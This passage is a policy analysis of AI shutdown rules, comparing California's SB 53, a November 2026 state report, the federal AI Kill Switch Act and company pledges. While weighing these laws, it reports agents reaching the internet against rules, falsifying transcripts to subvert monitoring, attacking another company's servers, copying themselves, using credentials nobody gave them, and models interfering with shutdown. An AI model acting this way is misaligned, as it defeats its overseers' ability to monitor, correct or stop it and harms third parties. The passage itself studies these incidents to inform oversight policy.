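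SB 53 requires a developer to comply with its own framework, but doesn't specify what the framework must say about shutdown. If a developer promised quarterly shutdown drills in its framework, it would have to hold them. It could later delete that promise, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. A loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model copied itself onto another company's server and nobody was hurt, the copying alone would therefore not require a report.

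The July attack might have qualified by another route, because SB 53 also counts a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, so the exception probably doesn't cover the agents that falsified their transcripts. But the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and whether it did is open to dispute.

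To reduce opposition to SB 53, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold, according to the California Assembly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this lighter approach on the grounds that legislating too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting too long may leave people exposed. SB 53 therefore makes companies produce evidence that later laws can use. This is a reasonable defence of a first law, and the paper argues that more should follow. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, so SB 53's gaps matter outside California too.

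Prosecutors can act without a new statute. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). If the state wins, the judgment could push developers to improve monitoring, but a lawsuit comes only after the harm.

### The November recommendations

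On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered officials and outside experts to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, including a possible duty to build an emergency shutoff, an idea he had previously vetoed. The order itself did not require companies to install one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. The order also sped up two new laws on organisations that audit AI systems.

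California's Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the emergency services office and four outside experts (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

The California proposal goes further on tested shutdown than any binding text in the table. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, every large developer would need a tested plan for shutting down its models, and an independent evaluator would check it. The developer would also have to look for ways the plan could fail, such as a model resisting shutdown, a model copying its weights elsewhere, or an outsider getting into the shutdown controls.

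Al Bayan's Arabic-language article *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that developers would have to coordinate with their cloud providers and that independent testers would repeat the tests periodically. The procedures would cover training runs, autonomous agents and customers' access. These requirements are fairly close to the shutdown path and drills described earlier, but OpenAI's stop in November raises the question of whether a company would pass under the law if the model stopped producing output but the job's own code kept running.

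Companies would also have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, usually within 48 hours instead of 15 days. How much difference this would have made in 2026 depends on what counts as a loss of control. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents had reached the internet against the rules. If that had counted, the state would have known by about 28 May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began. If only the attack had counted, the shorter deadline would have made no difference, because OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it.

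The plan's one limit on resources is a cap that the state could set on the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI systems doing AI research. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) describes the worry behind the cap as a model that designs its own successor without human input. The cap would slow that down, but it wouldn't stop an agent from starting 63 copies of itself to buy cardboard. Wiblin also warns that companies may relabel AI research as something else unless the law defines it carefully.

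All of this depends on people who can check a company's claims. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters. The report recommends that the state license evaluators and consider assigning them to companies. Both measures would help, but neither would quickly produce more evaluators. Wiblin notes that there aren't yet enough qualified ones to audit every developer in depth.

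Legislators return on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to put incident reporting and "real shutdown authority" into law. A law passed next year would normally take effect in January 2028. It could take effect immediately if two-thirds of both houses agreed, or about three months after the end of a special session if a simple majority passed it there.

### The AI Kill Switch Act as introduced

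Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the federal bill on 23 July. It covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million of computing at market prices. The bill applies to companies that operate such a system, offer it to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

These figures are starting points. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year. It would have to consider, among other things, the burden on small businesses and how companies make their models' weights available.

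The bill would require a covered company to have the technical ability to stop the model's output, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The company would have 15 days to report a covered incident. These incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown order, a system that hides its actions from monitoring, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does 100 million dollars of damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", such as a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights. That access is an important step in self-replication, but the bill would not limit how many copies a company may run.

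Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that developers would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. The bill's text is weaker on throttling. It tells DHS only to consider requiring a graduated set of measures, including slower output, less computing power, the loss of a particular capability, and a switch to a backup or an earlier version.

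That would be unfortunate, because a weak suspicion can justify a slowdown when it wouldn't justify a shutdown. DHS would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and milder measures are the obvious way to reduce that risk.

If DHS determines that a covered incident has occurred, it may order a proportionate response. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the data a running system sends back about itself), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. DHS must verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. The company may ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but this doesn't suspend the order. It has 60 days to go to court.

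The duty to preserve telemetry is useful because a hasty shutdown can destroy evidence. But the duty begins with the order, and the bill doesn't say what a company must record before then, so the company may have no record of details such as the exact time of an action.

Failing to maintain the shutdown capability could cost a company up to 2 million dollars a day, and defying an order could cost up to 20 million a day. A company just above the revenue threshold earns about 1.4 million dollars a day from the technology, so each day of defiance could cost it two weeks' revenue. For a company that earns 50 billion dollars a year, the same penalty would be only about a seventh of a day's revenue, so the threat of a court order probably matters more than the penalty.

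### Drills, tests and unreleased models

The bill's duty to verify a shutdown applies only after an order, and its text doesn't require a drill beforehand. Its sponsors could reply that a company doesn't "maintain" a shutdown capability that has never worked, and that DHS could investigate a company that had let its capability deteriorate. DHS might also require a drill in its rules, but the bill doesn't require it to, and the standards it must publish within 180 days are voluntary.

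Another clause makes this gap a little worse. A technical defect isn't a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is fair to a company that finds a fault in a drill and repairs it, but a company that never runs drills also gets 30 days after its shutdown fails in a real emergency.

The exclusion for tests is clearer. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) The exclusion makes sense for Palisade's arithmetic quiz, where a model that interferes with its shutdown gives researchers a useful result and hurts nobody. It makes much less sense when a system's actions reach beyond the test. Lawyers for DHS could argue that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment.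 Lawyers for OpenAI could reply that "other structured testing" has no such condition. The sponsors could settle this by adding one sentence that ends the exclusion where a system affects anyone outside the test.

The bill does not cover a company that offers nothing to third parties. It is less clear whether it covers the models that a company like OpenAI keeps to itself while selling access to others. The answer depends on the word "such". The bill covers a company that makes "such technology" available, and then requires a shutdown capability for "a covered technology of such covered entity". This could mean that once a company sells access to one large model, its duties extend to every model it has that passes the computing threshold, or that they cover only the models it sells. The first reading seems more natural, but a company facing fines of 20 million dollars a day would have good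 reason to argue for the second.

The bill might therefore have covered the July attack, but a court could easily have decided otherwise. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved, so OpenAI couldn't have relied entirely on the argument about unreleased models. The exclusion for tests would have been a better defence. The draft is stamped 13 July, the day the attack ended and a week before OpenAI worked out what had happened. This may explain why the text fits the case so poorly, although the sponsors announced the bill as a response to the attack.

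Even with the exclusion removed, an order would have come too late to stop the attack, because DHS can act only after an incident has occurred. OpenAI would have had until 4 August, three weeks after the attack ended, to report its part. California's plan is better because it would let officials act on an imminent threat.

The bill could have helped afterwards, when OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down the research model's entire family but had missed one version. If DHS had ordered that shutdown, its inspectors would have had to check it and might have found the remaining version first.

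The bill's prospects are poor for now. It went to a committee, and if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Wiblin thinks supporters of AI rules as strong as California's don't yet have the votes to override a presidential veto.

### What companies have promised

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and it has no legal force. Newsom called this kind of self-regulation "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". An auditor could ask to see a shutdown drill, but the reported terms don't require one.

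The companies' own safety frameworks deal with the subject more directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability that Kinniment and colleagues had defined, but placed it in a category for further research that carried fewer obligations than the one for biological and cyber risks. Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. These were sensible steps, but they left each company to decide whether its model had become dangerous and what to do about it.

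OpenAI's promises since July are more specific. On paper, its 30-minute rule for alerts and the 35-second stop in Control Room go further than any American law requires.

Companies can easily withdraw promises like these. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. A company can have good reasons for such a change, such as concern that pausing alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead. Under SB 53, a promise carries more weight in a company's official framework than in a blog post, so OpenAI could usefully add its 30-minute rule to its framework.

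### Who should be able to order a shutdown

Developers are best placed to act quickly because they know which machines are running what. A government that must first consult two other departments won't respond within 35 seconds. Developers also bear much of the loss from a wrong decision, which gives them a reason to decide carefully.

The same cost gives them a reason to wait, and OpenAI's staff did wait after the alert in June. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argues in the sponsors' announcement that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network adds that reliable shutdown is good for business, because customers will trust a developer that can stop its agents. He may be right about products, but customers don't see internal research models, so a legal duty would add most there.

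A government kill switch has its own dangers, and something like one has already been tried. In June, the US Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after a report that researchers had bypassed one model's safeguards. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, the order restricted access only for foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't verify nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

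Lieu's office cites this episode as evidence that officials had to reach "awkwardly" for an export law because they had no proper tool. A critic of government power could respond that officials shut off a product for all its users, apparently without meaning to, and might do so again if they had broader shutdown powers.

California's proposal contains most of what a good law would need to reduce this danger. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence to issue an order, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order in the meantime, and the emergency services office would have to investigate afterwards. Wiblin still expects due process challenges to the shutdown power, along with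 claims that the wider plan restricts free speech or reaches beyond California's borders.

Bureau of AI argues that the legal power matters less than whether anyone knows what evidence triggers it and who may act, and whether the procedure has ever been tested. That seems right, but these things are harder to judge in Washington than they should be, because the White House has decided not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). Developers and the public therefore can't use it to tell which results would worry the government.

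California and the federal government also disagree. California can act sooner, and many of the companies are there. But other states and countries use the same models and would have no vote on a shutdown that California ordered. Newsom wants Congress to adopt his framework or treat it as a minimum. The risk of conflicting orders seems small if both governments can only stop a system, but it would be larger if one of them could order a system back on.

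If several parties can each shut down a system, a dangerous one is more likely to be stopped, but so is a safe one. Suppose the developer and a regulator would each fail to stop a dangerous system 20 per cent of the time, independently. Both would fail only 4 per cent of the time. But if each also had a 1 per cent chance per year of stopping a safe system by mistake, the combined risk would be about 2 per cent per year. That seems acceptable when a pause delays work by an hour, but not when hospitals depend on the system, which is another argument for the graduated measures.

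The California plan is therefore about right to have the developer act first and the state step in only if the developer can't or won't. The plan probably needs one addition, because in June nobody at OpenAI refused to act; they thought they didn't need to. A state official would have had grounds to overrule them only if someone had told the state about the alert, so the reporting rules matter at least as much as the power to give orders.

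### Whether the switch is a distraction

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who once led machine-learning ethics at X, thinks talk of kill switches lets the industry off too lightly. She thinks the underlying problem is that "agents are being given tools and credentials they do not need", as Zee News quotes her. She wants effective shutdown capabilities and independent testing, but she objects to presenting the July attack as a machine's rebellion that calls for a big off switch.

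The mathematician Cathy O'Neil, also quoted there, objects to blaming the agent at all, because OpenAI designed and ran the test. In the same source, Constantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London says that a company lost control during its own testing. A switch also helps only once somebody has noticed the problem, and in most of the 2026 incidents nobody had noticed.

The table supports Chowdhury. Its column on resources and copies is nearly empty, and nothing in SB 53 or the federal bill requires checking whether an agent needs the password it holds. Lawmakers have paid far more attention to stopping agents than to what agents may hold. The shared login at OpenAI, which made agents hard to tell apart, is the kind of fault she means.

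But giving the agents fewer credentials would have solved only part of the problem in July, because they also used credentials that nobody had given them. An agent with no spare passwords can still find one, and someone then has to shut it down. Some agents, such as those that test security software, also need dangerous tools to do their jobs. The packaging firm's agent can't buy boxes unless it can commit the firm's money.

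The stronger reply to Chowdhury is that a serious shutdown rule would also force companies to deal with the problem she raises. To pass California's proposed drill, a developer would have to show that every account and permission its agents hold stops working, so it would need a complete list of them. A company that makes such a list for the first time will probably find permissions that no agent needs. A rule that requires only a shutdown switch would let the company skip the list, and the federal bill as introduced is closer to that kind of rule.
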